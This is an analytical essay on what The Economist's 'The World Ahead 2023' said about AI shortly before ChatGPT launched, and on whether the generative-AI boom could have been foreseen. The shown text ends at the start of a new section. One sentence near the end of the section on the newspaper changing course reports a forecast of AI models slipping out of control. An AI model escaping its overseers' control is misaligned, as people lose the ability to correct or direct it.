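# The Economist's "The World Ahead 2023": what it said about AI weeks before ChatGPT

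## What the edition said about AI, and what it left out

The World Ahead is The Economist's annual guide to the coming year. The 2023 edition went online in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a worldwide boom in AI. Contributors to the edition wrote about AI mainly as a market worth $500bn and as the reason the American government had restricted exports of computer chips to China. AI does not appear in any headline on the contents page, in the editor's ten trends for the year, or in a glossary of 23 terms that The Economist expected readers to need in 2023.

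Tom Standage edited "The World Ahead 2023", and The Economist's own correspondents wrote most of the articles, which ran from British politics through business, science and culture to a closing obituary. The Economist (2022) also announced thirteen guest contributors, among them Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister of Scotland, and the musician Brian Eno. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister research business, supplied forecasts for 15 industries, and the firm Good Judgment supplied probabilities from its "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Several groups working in different ways therefore had a chance to raise the subject of AI, so its thin treatment was not one columnist's oversight.

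The Economist put the glossary and some other articles online on November 14th 2022. Standage's ten themes were online by the 15th, and the full digital edition followed on the 18th. Print copies reached newsstands from the 29th (later in the United States, because of Thanksgiving), and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th. It would be unfair to fault the editors for not naming a product that was not yet public, but it is fair to ask whether the technology behind it deserved a place in the edition.

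That technology already had names. *Generative AI* means AI systems that produce text, images, code or sound in response to a request. Many of these systems are built on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A *large language model* is a foundation model that learns from text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is one example, and ChatGPT let anyone use a later model from the same family through a chat window. The Economist knew the vocabulary, having put foundation models on its cover in June 2022.

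### Ten trends and 23 terms

In *Ten trends to watch in the coming year*, Standage named the war in Ukraine as the main force shaping 2023. His first seven trends cover the war, recession, energy and climate, China's possible peak, divisions in America, other places where fighting might break out, and shifting alliances. The eighth is the recovery of tourism. Technology first appears in the ninth, a "metaverse reality check" about whether people would want to work and play in virtual worlds. Standage expected Apple's first headset and Meta's next strategic decision to provide some answers. He also suggested that passkeys, a replacement for passwords, might prove more immediately useful. The tenth trend promotes the glossary.

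The letter comes closest to mentioning AI near the end, where it lists "rapid social and technological change" among the things that make the world unstable. A year later, *Tom Standage’s ten trends to watch in 2024* included AI among its trends.

Standage also graded the previous year's edition, in *How The Economist's predictions for 2022 stacked up*. He counted two big misses, the war and the persistence of inflation, against a longer list of hits that included several elections and the importance of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. He didn't list AI as a hit or a miss, and it was also absent from his list for 2023.

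The online contents page lists six articles in the science and technology section, on psychedelic medicines, next-generation vaccines, spacecraft, the metaverse, sexual well-being and electric air taxis. *A reality check for the metaverse is coming* (2022), by Tim Cross, The Economist's technology and society editor, does not mention AI. Nvidia, whose chips later became a symbol of the AI boom, appears there only as one of several firms with metaverse ambitions. The print edition had a seventh piece, a guest essay on the threat that quantum computers pose to today's encryption. That essay, *Jack Hidary says you can’t afford to ignore quantum computing* (Hidary, 2022), does not mention AI either.

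The glossary is the more telling case, because generative AI would have qualified for it. In *23 items of vocabulary you’ll need to know in 2023*, Adams, Braun and colleagues (2022) recalled how the pandemic had taught the public to say "spike protein" and the war had taught it "HIMARS", an American rocket launcher, then asked which specialist terms would spread next. By a rough sorting, ten of their 23 answers concern energy and climate, such as "aridification" and "virtual power plant". Three come from military strategy, and four from work and city life, including "productivity paranoia" and the "doughnut effect" (the drift of residents from city centres to suburbs). "Vertiport" and "cislunar" relate to air taxis and the space around the Moon. The remaining four come from digital technology: eSIMs, post-quantum cryptography, mixed reality and passkeys.

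The entry on eSIMs, which replace the physical chip in a phone with a digital code, shows that Adams and colleagues were thinking about how technologies spread. Phones had contained eSIMs since 2017, they noted, but Apple's decision to sell the iPhone 14 in America without a slot for the old chip would force millions of people to start using them. The pattern they described also fit large language models, which had been available for years and were about to reach the public through one product.

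Not every informed reader noticed the gap at the time. A few weeks after publication, Wladawsky-Berger, who works on the digital economy at MIT and Stanford, summarised the edition for a website about emerging technology, in an article also titled *The World Ahead 2023*. He chose to discuss energy, business costs and China, and did not mention that AI was missing.

### A $500bn market

The edition's most specific statement about AI is a forecast that the AI market will grow to $500bn. The EIU gave this figure twice in *Ten business trends for 2023, and forecasts for 15 industries*. It appears in the fifth business trend, alongside a prediction that device sales will disappoint, and again in the forecast for information technology, which credits it to IDC, a market-research firm. Neither passage explains what the AI market includes. The surrounding sentences are about companies using technology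 to predict demand, track supplies and protect data, and about automation as an answer to high wages.

The EIU reported IDC's view accurately. According to TV Technology's *IDC*, a trade-press account of the forecast, IDC expected worldwide AI revenues to grow by 19.6% to $432.8bn in 2022 and to pass $500bn in 2023. In a September release, IDC (2022) was slightly more optimistic, forecasting nearly $450bn for 2022 and yearly growth in the high teens after that, which implies about $530bn for 2023.

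IDC's AI tracker adds up software, hardware and services, and its definition of AI software is very broad. It includes both "AI-centric" applications, which would cease to exist without their AI, and "non-centric" ones, in which AI helps with certain tasks but which would still work without it. A program for managing sales contacts that also predicts which customers are likely to buy would presumably count as non-centric.

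The second group was much larger. Of the $383.3bn IDC counted for 2021, more than $340bn was software, and AI-centric applications made up only 12.9% of the software market. On that split, nearly $300bn, or about three-quarters of the "AI market", came from programs that did not need AI to run. Hardware, including the servers companies bought for AI work, came to $18.8bn.

This makes the forecast hard to check. IDC also publishes a Spending Guide, which counts only AI-centric applications, and IDC (2023) used it to put worldwide business spending on AI at $166bn for 2023. That is a third of the EIU's number, but it does not show that the forecast failed, because the two products measure different things. Another release, which IDC (2023) updated that December, valued AI-centric software at $64bn in 2022, excluding generative AI. A proper test would need IDC's count for 2023 under the broad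 definition of 2022. Even then, the result would depend heavily on which ordinary business programs IDC judged to contain enough AI to qualify.

The forecast could have been exactly right without hinting at the boom. TV Technology reported a separate IDC estimate that businesses would spend nearly $16bn on generative AI in 2023, which is about 3% of $500bn and smaller than the uncertainty in that total. A reader who took the EIU's figure seriously in November 2022 would have pictured a big, steadily growing market for business software, which is mostly what IDC was measuring.

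### The chip controls

AI plays a larger part in *The tech war between America and China is just getting started* (2022), by Don Weinland, The Economist's China business and finance editor. On October 7th 2022 the American government had announced new export controls on advanced technology. Weinland wrote that American companies could no longer sell China the most advanced chips, or the software and equipment needed to design and make them. He presented these measures as meant to obstruct the development of AI.

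Based on that reading, Weinland expected that in 2023 the Biden administration would add restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology firms, and thought it might also stop TikTok, the Chinese-controlled video app, from collecting Americans' personal data. Analysts believed that the list of off-limits companies, most of them tied to the Chinese government, would expand to many more private firms, including those working on facial recognition and other kinds of AI. Weinland also expected stricter enforcement, because banned products were still reaching Chinese buyers, and even tighter controls if tension over Taiwan rose.

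Weinland expected the Chinese government to keep steering its technology industry away from shopping and food-delivery apps and towards semiconductors and AI. He cited analysts at Jefferies, a broker, who expected new state subsidies for leading AI and software companies. He doubted that the money would be well spent and worried that Xi Jinping's heavy-handedness would stifle innovation, but he thought the policy was unlikely to change in 2023.

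So at least one writer in the edition assumed that AI mattered enough for two great powers to fight over, a view that fits poorly with the ten trends. But Weinland treated AI as a strategic asset, like oil or uranium, that governments try to secure for themselves and deny to rivals. The only form of AI he named was facial recognition. He did not discuss what newer systems could do, or suggest that office workers and schoolchildren might soon be using them.

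### Automation without AI

At least one other article mentions AI. In *Kuseni Dlamini says Africa must better harness technology*, Dlamini (2022) wrote that "artificial intelligence and robots offer new possibilities" and that Africans must ride the wave instead of being swept aside. Dlamini, who chaired the retailer Massmart and the drugmaker Aspen Pharmacare, then discussed green minerals, vaccines and investment.

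By contrast, the edition gives automation a good deal of space, nearly always in the form of machines that do physical work. The EIU expected robotaxis on the roads of China and the United Arab Emirates, trials of almost driverless vehicles in two German cities, and 200 robots in a new warehouse for the Australian retailer Myer. The obituary page was about supermarket cashiers, who were moving "down the conveyor-belt to obsolescence", according to its headline. In a guest essay, *Kim Povlsen says we should welcome robots, not fear them*, the president of a robot manufacturer argued that ageing countries short of workers have little choice but to automate (Povlsen, 2022). He described robots as doing "simple, repetitive tasks" while people moved into jobs that demand more problem-solving. He did not mention AI or consider that software might begin to do the problem-solving too.

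The articles on industries that generative AI would soon unsettle do not mention it either. Tom Wainwright, the technology and media editor, predicted in *As Hollywood turns 100, movie consumption is being transformed* (2022) that what people watch, and how, would change more in the next few years than in the previous century, but he expected the change to come from streaming, mobile phones and home-made video. Ludwig Siegele, in *The downturn is unlikely to decimate Europe’s tech industry again* (2022), credited the strength of European startups to cloud computing, experienced founders and local capital. Callum Williams did not mention AI in his gloomy outlook for productivity, *Hopes for a post-pandemic productivity surge will be disappointed* (2022).

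Guy Scriven's piece is perhaps the most surprising of these, since he was The Economist's US technology editor and wrote from San Francisco. In *Big tech will benefit most from the meltdown* (2022), he asked which technology firms would come out ahead in 2023, and sorted them by region, sector and size. He favoured makers of business software, cloud providers and the five giants, which together held more than $500bn in cash. Several of his picks became central to the AI boom, but he chose them for their long contracts and ample cash.

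The accompanying podcasts covered the same subjects. The contents page lists six episodes, on forecasting, American politics, India's population, China, the year's buzzwords and the energy crisis. In the buzzwords episode, according to The Economist's description, Standage and two colleagues quizzed each other on nine of the glossary terms, from "dead pool" (a reservoir too low to release water downstream) to "passkeys".

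Standage had been more adventurous on the same podcast five months earlier. In an episode of The Economist's *The World Ahead* (2022) from June 20th, he imagined children in 2042 learning from AI personal assistants. One of his guests was Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons online. Khan then wrote an essay for the 2023 edition on almost the same subject. Khan (2022), in *Sal Khan says reinventing education will close the learning gap*, began with Aristotle tutoring Alexander the Great and asked how every child could have something similar. He proposed practice software and human volunteers who tutor over Zoom, and did not mention AI.

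Yet Khan was one of the few outsiders who saw OpenAI's GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023. Sternlicht (2023), in *Khan Academy’s founder says AI ‘coaches’ will soon submit essays to teachers*, reported that Khan gained access at some point in 2022 and recognised at once how much cheating the model could make possible. His forecast about personal tutoring in the edition did not mention AI, perhaps because he finished the essay before he saw GPT-4 or because he was not free to discuss it.

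## How its closest forecasts turned out

Two articles in the edition dealt with questions that AI would soon dominate. Tim Cross, writing about the metaverse, asked what consumers would take up after the smartphone. He was right to doubt the technologies he discussed, but his list of candidates was wrong. Callum Williams asked whether a burst of innovation was about to make workers more productive. His forecast was too gloomy for America in 2023, though AI probably had little to do with that.

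### The Next Big Thing

Cross wrote in The Economist that, after desktop computers, the consumer internet and the smartphone, the industry was "past due its Next Big Thing". The first of his two candidates was headsets for virtual reality (VR), which shuts out the wearer's surroundings, or augmented reality (AR), which adds information to them. The second was the metaverse, a three-dimensional internet that would feel something like a vast video game.

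Cross gave good reasons for doubt. Shops had sold VR headsets since the 1990s, and phones could already run AR apps without a headset. IDC put worldwide headset sales at only about 11m in 2021, around two-thirds of them Meta's. Meta had spent more than $27bn on the metaverse since 2021 while its share price slumped. Cross concluded that nobody was sure whether any of this was the future of computing.

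The doubts were sound. IDC later reported that headset shipments had fallen by about a fifth in 2022, to 8.8m, so the market that Cross called "small but growing" was already shrinking when he wrote. Apple announced its headset, the Vision Pro, in June 2023 but did not start selling it until February 2024, so Standage's expectation of a 2023 launch was half right. It cost $3,499, more than the $3,000 guess Cross had repeated, and remained a niche product. Meta did change its emphasis. In March 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told staff that AI was now the company's largest single investment. But Meta also kept spending on the metaverse, and its metaverse division lost about $16bn that year, more than in 2022.

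Many others were sceptical of the metaverse. The research firm Forrester expected a metaverse "winter" in its *Predictions 2023*. In *Will the Metaverse and AR/VR Headsets Be IT's Next Big Thing?*, Wladawsky-Berger recalled an IBM experiment he had worked on from 2005, which built offices and museum tours inside the virtual world Second Life. IBM closed it in 2008 because nobody had found a serious use that matched the appeal of video games. He quoted Cross's question at length and, like Cross, did not suggest AI as an alternative.

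Choosing the right candidate was harder. Cross seems to have looked where the big consumer-technology firms were spending most visibly, which in 2022 meant headsets and virtual worlds. He may also have expected the next big thing to be a new device, since two of his three precedents were devices. ChatGPT ran in a web browser on the phones and laptops that people already owned, so it could spread far faster than a device they had to buy.

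ChatGPT became what Cross meant by a Next Big Thing, a product that hundreds of millions of people open every week. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100m monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. OpenAI reported 100m *weekly* users that November, 800m in October 2025 and 900m in February 2026. Comparing these numbers with IDC's figure of 11m for headsets is a little unfair to the headset-makers, because trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than buying a headset.

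Near the end of the article, Cross warned that "overnight revolutions are not how technology works". He pointed out that with the iPhone, Apple had perfected a formula that BlackBerry and Palm had been working on for years. The technology behind ChatGPT had a similarly long history, but the public adopted ChatGPT almost overnight.

### The boring twenties

Williams's article for The Economist was about the faded hope of a "roaring twenties" of new inventions and faster growth. Many economists had held that hope after scientists developed covid vaccines within months, and the newspaper had entertained it too. Its article *The pandemic could give way to an era of rapid productivity growth* noted that economists had almost given up on matching the post-war boom when computers set off another surge in productivity.

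By November 2022 Williams saw no "sign of an uptick in innovation". He offered several kinds of evidence:

- **Patents.** Worldwide filings had barely changed in 2021.
- **Investment.** Companies were spending more, but much of the money went on spare capacity and stocks of goods, which protect a firm against shortages without making its workers more productive.
- **Home-working.** People could concentrate better at home, but they missed chance conversations, and departments probably communicated less well.
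- **Ageing.** Populations were getting older, and older people, "generally speaking, have fewer ideas".

He added that covid was still keeping millions of people off work and that higher interest rates would discourage large investments. He concluded that economic growth in 2023 would be "more boring than roaring".

Much of this came from *The missing pandemic innovation boom* (2022), an analysis the newspaper had published in August with more of the numbers. American output per hour had grown half as fast in the 2010s as in the decade before. In the second quarter of 2022 America's GDP appeared to shrink by 0.1% while employers added 1.3m people to their payrolls. In Germany, stockpiling accounted for 9% of investment in late 2021, the highest share on record. A rough calculation for 31 countries put spending on "intellectual-property products" at about $3trn a year, below its pre-pandemic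 trend.

The August analysis also mentions AI, unlike Williams's article. The Economist wrote that in 2020 economists had talked excitedly about a wave of automation as companies invested in AI and machine learning. It then checked American imports of robots and found they were no higher than shortly before the pandemic. Robot imports can show whether factories are buying more machinery, but they could not have reflected the use of GPT-3 or any other AI system that customers reach over the internet. Patent filings have a similar weakness, because AI researchers were announcing many of their advances in freely available papers or by releasing a model.

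The analysis also presented the optimists' case more fully. Jason Draho of the bank UBS thought that, from 2024, the rest of the decade might resemble the late 1990s, when American productivity grew quickly. He reasoned that productivity often rises three to five years after business investment does. Williams acknowledged in November that some economists remained hopeful but left out the timetable. Including it would not have changed his forecast for 2023, although it might have made the pessimism seem less permanent.

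Williams expected productivity in the rich world generally to disappoint again in 2023, but in America it recovered. In February 2024 America's Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen by 1.2% in 2023, after falling in 2022. Its later revisions lifted the figure above 1.5%, the average for 2007 to 2019, and growth in 2024 exceeded 2%. The forecast was not wrong everywhere, however, because output per hour in the euro area fell in 2023.

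The American recovery came too early for AI to explain it. In late 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. If those firms were of average size and AI had raised their output per hour by a generous 10%, national productivity would have risen by about 0.4%. The survey may have missed employees who used chatbots without telling their managers, but such use was new and mostly occasional.

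Layoffs and rehiring could also provide a simpler explanation. Robert Gordon and Hassan Sayed, two economists cited in the August analysis, argued that American firms raised average output per hour in 2020 by dismissing their least productive workers, then lowered it again by rehiring them. Once the rehiring ended, productivity growth would look healthier even without new technology. One good year isn't enough to distinguish this effect from that of a new technology, or from an ordinary upswing in demand that keeps existing staff busier.

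The case that AI affected productivity is stronger in later data. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. His estimate combined solid growth in output with a large downward revision to the number of new jobs. Other causes could produce the same pattern, but by then AI was common enough in workplaces to be a plausible cause.

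The edition's main economic forecast was also wrong. The headline on its leading article called a global recession "inevitable" in 2023, and Standage expected a mild recession in America and a "more brutal" one in Europe. Germany's economy shrank a little, but America's grew and world output rose by roughly 3%. A year later Standage wrote that Western economies had done "better than expected".

### How the newspaper changed course

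The Economist's language column, Johnson, chose "hybrid work" as its word of the year in *And the word of 2022 is…*. For 2023 it chose "ChatGPT". The columnist, Lane Greene, said "no other choice made quite as much sense", according to the Daily Tribune's *ChatGPT* (2023).

Greene had also considered "generative AI" and "large language model". According to *From 'rizz' to ChatGPT, did you know these 'words' of the year?* (Tharoor, 2023), he preferred "ChatGPT" because people searched for it on Google more than 90 times as often as for either technical term. An entry for "generative AI", which the 2023 glossary lacked, would therefore have taught readers a term that most people never needed, because they used one company's brand name instead.

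In the next edition, *The World Ahead 2024*, Standage made AI the ninth of his ten trends, the position the metaverse had held a year earlier. He wrote that businesses were adopting the technology, that regulators were arguing over it, and that people worried about jobs and election meddling. The contents page lists an article on how AI models would become smaller and faster, and another on how AI would transform "every aspect of Hollywood storytelling". The previous edition's article on Hollywood's future was about streaming and mobile phones.

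The Economist became more confident about headsets even as it added AI to its picture of the future. In the 2023 edition, it asked under the headline of Cross's article whether the metaverse was really the next big thing. In the 2024 edition, published just before the Vision Pro went on sale, the line under a headline about the fight to control the headset market was "They are the next big tech platform".

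Standage's most precise claim about AI in the 2024 edition was that its biggest actual impact would be "faster coding". This was a shrewd choice, but the speed was hard to demonstrate for some time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. When allowed to use AI, the programmers took 19% longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

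The programmers in the trial were working on large projects they knew extremely well, where an AI assistant helps least. The tools also improved quickly. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first study who took part again were about 18% faster with AI. The margin of error was wide enough to include no gain, but METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Standage was right about where professional work would change most, but somewhat early about the speed.

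Whether coding was the *biggest* impact depends on what one counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations on consumer plans and found that only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. People more often wanted practical advice, information or help with writing. The sample leaves out specialised coding tools, so it understates how much programming people did with AI.

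In later editions Standage turned from what AI could do to how much it would cost. Standage (2024), in *Tom Standage’s ten trends to watch in 2025*, called the more than $1trn going into data centres the biggest gamble in business history and asked whether investors would lose their nerve. They did not in 2025. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the 2026 edition put that year's spending by large American technology firms at more than $400bn, against yearly AI revenues of about $50bn. Standage (2025), in *Tom Standage’s ten trends to watch in 2026*, asked whether the bubble would burst and expected worries about graduates' jobs to deepen. RIA Novosti's *Economist спрогнозировал рост напряженности вокруг ИИ в следующем году* (2026) reports that the newspaper forecast a growing backlash in 2027 over financial risks, cyberattacks and dependence on technology supply chains. Kommersant's *The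 Economist спрогнозировал главные события 2027 года* (2026) reports that the editors also listed AI models slipping out of control as one way reality had caught up with science fiction.

### No review of 2023

In the 2023 edition, Standage openly acknowledged the previous year's two big misses. The 2024 edition would have been the natural place to discuss the omission of AI, but its contents page lists no equivalent article about the predictions for 2023.

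Standage had discussed the edition earlier, on New Zealand radio on January 23rd 2023, nearly eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. RNZ's written summary, *Tom Standage on what lies ahead in 2023* (2023), reports that he again named the war and inflation as what the previous guide had got wrong, and that he expected about a third of the world to go into recession. He also said that adversity can drive innovation, giving clean energy as an example. The summary does not mention AI. Standage does not appear to have said publicly, then or since, that leaving AI out of the 2023 trends was a mistake. He came closest in his letter for 2024, where he included "rapid progress in artificial intelligence" among the reasons the world looked so different from a year or two before.

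## The case that the boom could have been foreseen

By mid-November 2022 there was plenty of public evidence that generative AI was about to become important, and The Economist had published some of it. On this view, the editors could have decided to give AI a place in the edition without inside knowledge of ChatGPT, based on their own June cover story and what had happened since.

No critic seems to have made this argument about the 2023 edition in print. The nearest thing is a complaint about the press in general. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, published that August, the New York Times technology columnist Roose (2022) wrote that journalists had to get better at explaining AI progress to non-experts, and he was scathing about editors who illustrate articles on AI software with photographs of factory robots. The edition's articles on automation, nearly all of them about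 machines that do physical work, had a similar problem, though applying Roose's complaint to them is an interpretation, since he was not writing about The World Ahead.

### The June 2022 issue

Five months before Cross went looking for the Next Big Thing, a leader (an unsigned editorial) in his own newspaper, The Economist, called foundation models "the next big thing in machine intelligence". The leader, *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, appeared in the issue of June 11th 2022.

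The leader predicted a revolution in "high-status brainwork", which the Industrial Revolution had not affected. The Economist doubted the long-held assumption that automation threatened routine jobs more than the work of artists, writers and programmers, although it expected AI models to serve mostly as a "software sidekick" that made people more productive. It also warned that AI had suffered setbacks before.

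A much longer briefing in The Economist explained why progress might continue. Models had kept improving as developers made them bigger and gave them more data, although many researchers had expected diminishing returns from adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 had 175bn parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, and the largest models of 2022 had over a trillion. A reader who accepted this pattern and knew that companies were building still larger models had reason to expect better ones in 2023.

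The bigger models also had abilities that their developers had not planned. GPT-3, for instance, could do some arithmetic just from learning patterns in text. The most useful of these abilities was writing code. Programmers with access to Copilot, an assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, already relied on it for a third of their code in the most important programming languages.

The briefing compared the models to printing presses, steam engines and electric motors. Economic historians call these general-purpose technologies, because they improve quickly, are useful in many industries and lead to further inventions. The comparison strongly implies that the models would be important but gives little indication of when, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

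Neither article gave a date by which ordinary people would use the technology, named a product that would bring it to them, or estimated how many would use it. The products in the briefing were mainly for professionals, such as software for documenting health-care calls or sifting customer feedback. The closest to ChatGPT was a writing tool based on GPT-3, which a Stanford student had adapted using 100 of the correspondent's articles. The correspondent found its phrasing "often duff", but it sometimes helped him finish a sentence.

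Most of this describes a *capability shift*, a change in what the best AI systems can do. The boom that followed ChatGPT was at first mainly an *adoption shift*, a change in how many people and firms use existing AI capabilities. The leader did identify the barrier to wider adoption, which was that developers were restricting access to the biggest models, partly for fear that people would use them to produce fake news. An editor planning a guide to 2023 could therefore have watched for companies relaxing those restrictions, which they soon did.

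### From a waiting list to millions of users

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company gave it to 200 people in March 2022 and was admitting 1,000 a week in April. By the time OpenAI opened it to everyone in September, 1.5m users were making over 2m images a day. Both numbers had roughly doubled by November 3rd, when OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3m users and 4m images a day. Microsoft was adding the technology to its search engine, Bing.

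Stability AI, a London company, went further in August by releasing Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. By mid-October, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded it and over a million people had registered for the company's website, according to Stability AI (2022). Its chief executive claimed over 10m daily users "across all channels", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital media firm Stability AI raises funds at $1 billion value*. That number is somewhat suspect, because the company was raising money and had no obvious way to count people who ran the model on their own computers.

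The success of image generators showed that millions of people would try generative AI once they could, and that OpenAI was willing to give the public access. It did not guarantee that a chatbot would succeed, because pictures are easier to share and enjoy than paragraphs.

There was also direct evidence about text. Jasper, which sold marketers a writing tool that relied on GPT-3, had over 70,000 paying users, according to *Generating Investment*, an article in an AI newsletter. On October 17th *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round* (Rogenmoser, 2022) put the company's value at $1.5bn. Stability AI announced $101m of funding the same day. Four days later The New York Times published *A Coming-Out Party for Generative A.I., Silicon Valley’s New Craze* (2022), with a subheading about "the arrival of a new A.I. boom". The first articles from The World Ahead went online about three weeks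 after that.

The investment figures are ambiguous evidence that the boom could have been foreseen. Griffith and Metz (2023), in *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom*, reported that investors put at least $1.37bn into generative-AI companies in 2022, almost as much as in the previous five years combined. But that total includes December, after ChatGPT's release, and Meta alone was spending many times as much on the metaverse. American venture capitalists had put $115bn into AI companies of all kinds in 2021, according to the June briefing. Anyone guided only by the amounts invested would have written about the metaverse, as Cross did. Growth was a better guide, since DALL·E's users were doubling within weeks while headset sales were falling.

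Karpf answered Roose in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype* on the day Roose's column appeared, complaining that the discussion of AI had got "a little out of hand". Even so, he thought that the AI companies, unlike the promoters of the metaverse, had something real to show.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Some forecasters expected generative AI to spread in 2023. Only forecasts dated before November 30th 2022 are a fair comparison, because anyone writing in December could see ChatGPT's success, and this rules out some good predictions. In Battelle Media's *Grading my 2023 Predictions* (2023), John Battelle took credit for expecting Microsoft to offer companies a ChatGPT trained on their own data. He was right, but he discussed ChatGPT's faults by name in his forecast, so it is weak evidence of what an editor could have known in mid-November.

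The best-known early forecast came from the research firm Forrester. Forrester (2022), released on October 25th, focused mainly on consumers' and employees' trust in companies. One of its AI forecasts read, "Ten percent of Fortune 500 enterprises will generate content with AI tools." Forrester reasoned that people could never write fast enough to meet the demand for personalised material. One of its analysts said in VentureBeat's *5 ways Forrester predicts AI will be indispensable in 2023* that they had cut a list of 15 to 20 candidates to the five they considered likely and well supported.

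A year later, Forrester wrote of this prediction in *Were Our Predictions For 2023 Correct?* (2023), "We blew this one out of the water." It cited a survey in which 52% of enterprises said they had a company-wide strategy for generative AI. But a company can have a strategy without generating content, and the survey was not a count of Fortune 500 companies. The prediction was probably still correct, though it was easy to fulfil, since 10% of the Fortune 500 is 50 companies and each might qualify with a few advertisements.

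Forrester had also predicted that AI would write 10% of the world's code and tests in 2023, a much bolder claim that it did not grade in the review. It attributed one of its failed predictions to generative AI. Its analysts had expected large software firms to buy many small makers of customer-service technology, but the large firms began building generative AI into their own products instead. Forrester had foreseen that companies would use these tools, but not how much the tools would disrupt its other forecasts.

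Forrester also had a commercial reason to say that companies would need AI. It sells research and advice, and it ended its AI predictions by inviting readers to book a "guidance session". Microsoft offered the full report on the website of Azure, its cloud-computing business. These interests justify caution about the forecast but not dismissing it, since Forrester was also selling research on the metaverse when it told clients that the metaverse market was about to cool.

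Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, was more emphatic. In his post *AI*, he named "Artificial intelligence" as the technology of 2023. He noted that GitHub's Copilot was already writing much of its users' code and added, "Look for a profusion of 'CoPilot for ___' apps coming soon." In the first half of 2023 Microsoft announced Copilots for its office programs, cybersecurity and Windows. The post is undated, but it mentions the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, describes Stability AI's October funding as "last month" and advertises an event on December 7th. It also describes text generators as "coming soon", which Galloway is unlikely to have written after ChatGPT's release. He therefore probably wrote it in the second half of November, within days of the edition's publication.

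In *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI*, published in Fortune on November 8th, Kahn (2022) wrote that the hype would probably grow in the coming months as companies rushed to build language models into their products. He meant this partly as a warning. He had just interviewed two critics of the technology, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Chomsky thought language models had almost no scientific interest but compared them to snowploughs, which are useful without working the way people do, so it was possible to expect a boom without believing that the models understood anything.

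Other specialists missed it. Gartner, another research firm, had put generative AI first in its list of technology trends for 2022 and expected it to produce 10% of all data by 2025 (Gartner, 2021). It left generative AI off its list for 2023, which it published on the day Jasper and Stability AI announced their funding (Gartner, 2022). The new list included the metaverse and "superapps", which host smaller apps made by other companies. It also had two entries on AI, one about systems that keep retraining themselves on new data and the other about managing risks. Gartner's analysts may have felt that they had already covered generative AI and needed something new. The Economist's editors, who had put the subject on their cover in June, may have felt the same way.

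The most informative miss came from Benaich and Hogarth (2022), who both followed AI professionally. The Economist had quoted Hogarth in its June briefing. *State of AI Report 2022*, published on October 11th, covered image generators, coding assistants and new AI companies in detail. None of its nine forecasts for the following year was about a chatbot for the general public. The closest was that a technology giant would invest more than $1bn in a company such as OpenAI, which Microsoft did in January 2023.

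State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded five of the nine predictions as hits, one as partly right and three as misses. The grading was a little generous. A forecast that new audio tools would attract 100,000 *developers* counted as a hit because two companies each claimed a million *users*. The record was still decent for such specific predictions, but they did not include ChatGPT, the product that mattered most. OpenAI itself did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular.

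### Picking the winners afterwards

The main reply to this is that people who were right are easy to find once the answer is known. Every autumn, commentators announce that some technology will transform the coming year. Galloway himself lists earlier candidates in his post, including 3D printing and blockchain, and says most did not live up to the hype. If headsets had taken off in 2023, we could have searched the same magazines and blogs and found people who had predicted that too.

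Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, two management scholars, argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. Good forecasters treat a promising sign with caution, because most promising things do not become enormous hits. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to such signs make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme does happen. Denrell and Fang supported their argument with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the records of economists in a Wall Street Journal survey.

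A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 excitable commentators predict a technological revolution every year, while 100 careful ones predict one only when the evidence is good, and so catch 30% of real revolutions. When a revolution arrives, 130 people can say they saw it coming, and more than three-quarters of them are excitable commentators who would have predicted one in any other year too.

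The reply greatly weakens the forecasts as evidence. Forrester publishes many predictions every year and Galloway makes them regularly, so one success each does not prove much skill. The reply is weaker against the user numbers, which were public before anyone knew whether a boom would follow. These numbers are also a selection, since people rarely look up the growth figures of products that faded, but 3m people were already making pictures with DALL·E, so that figure did not depend on a lucky guess.

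The editors did not need to predict a revolution to include generative AI. A subject needs only a reasonable chance of mattering to belong among ten trends "to watch" or 23 terms that readers might need. The glossary had an entry for "vertiport", a place for air taxis to land, when no city had a regular air-taxi service. Standage included the metaverse to ask whether people would really want to use it. He could have asked the same question about generative AI, which millions of people had already started using by then.

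## The case that the boom could not have been foreseen

The people who built ChatGPT knew far more about it than any journalist could, and hardly any of them expected it to be a hit. In the same year, skilled forecasters spent months on questions about AI and still underestimated how fast it would progress. If neither better information nor better methods helped, it seems harsh to blame the editors of a general newspaper for missing the boom.

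### A low-key research preview

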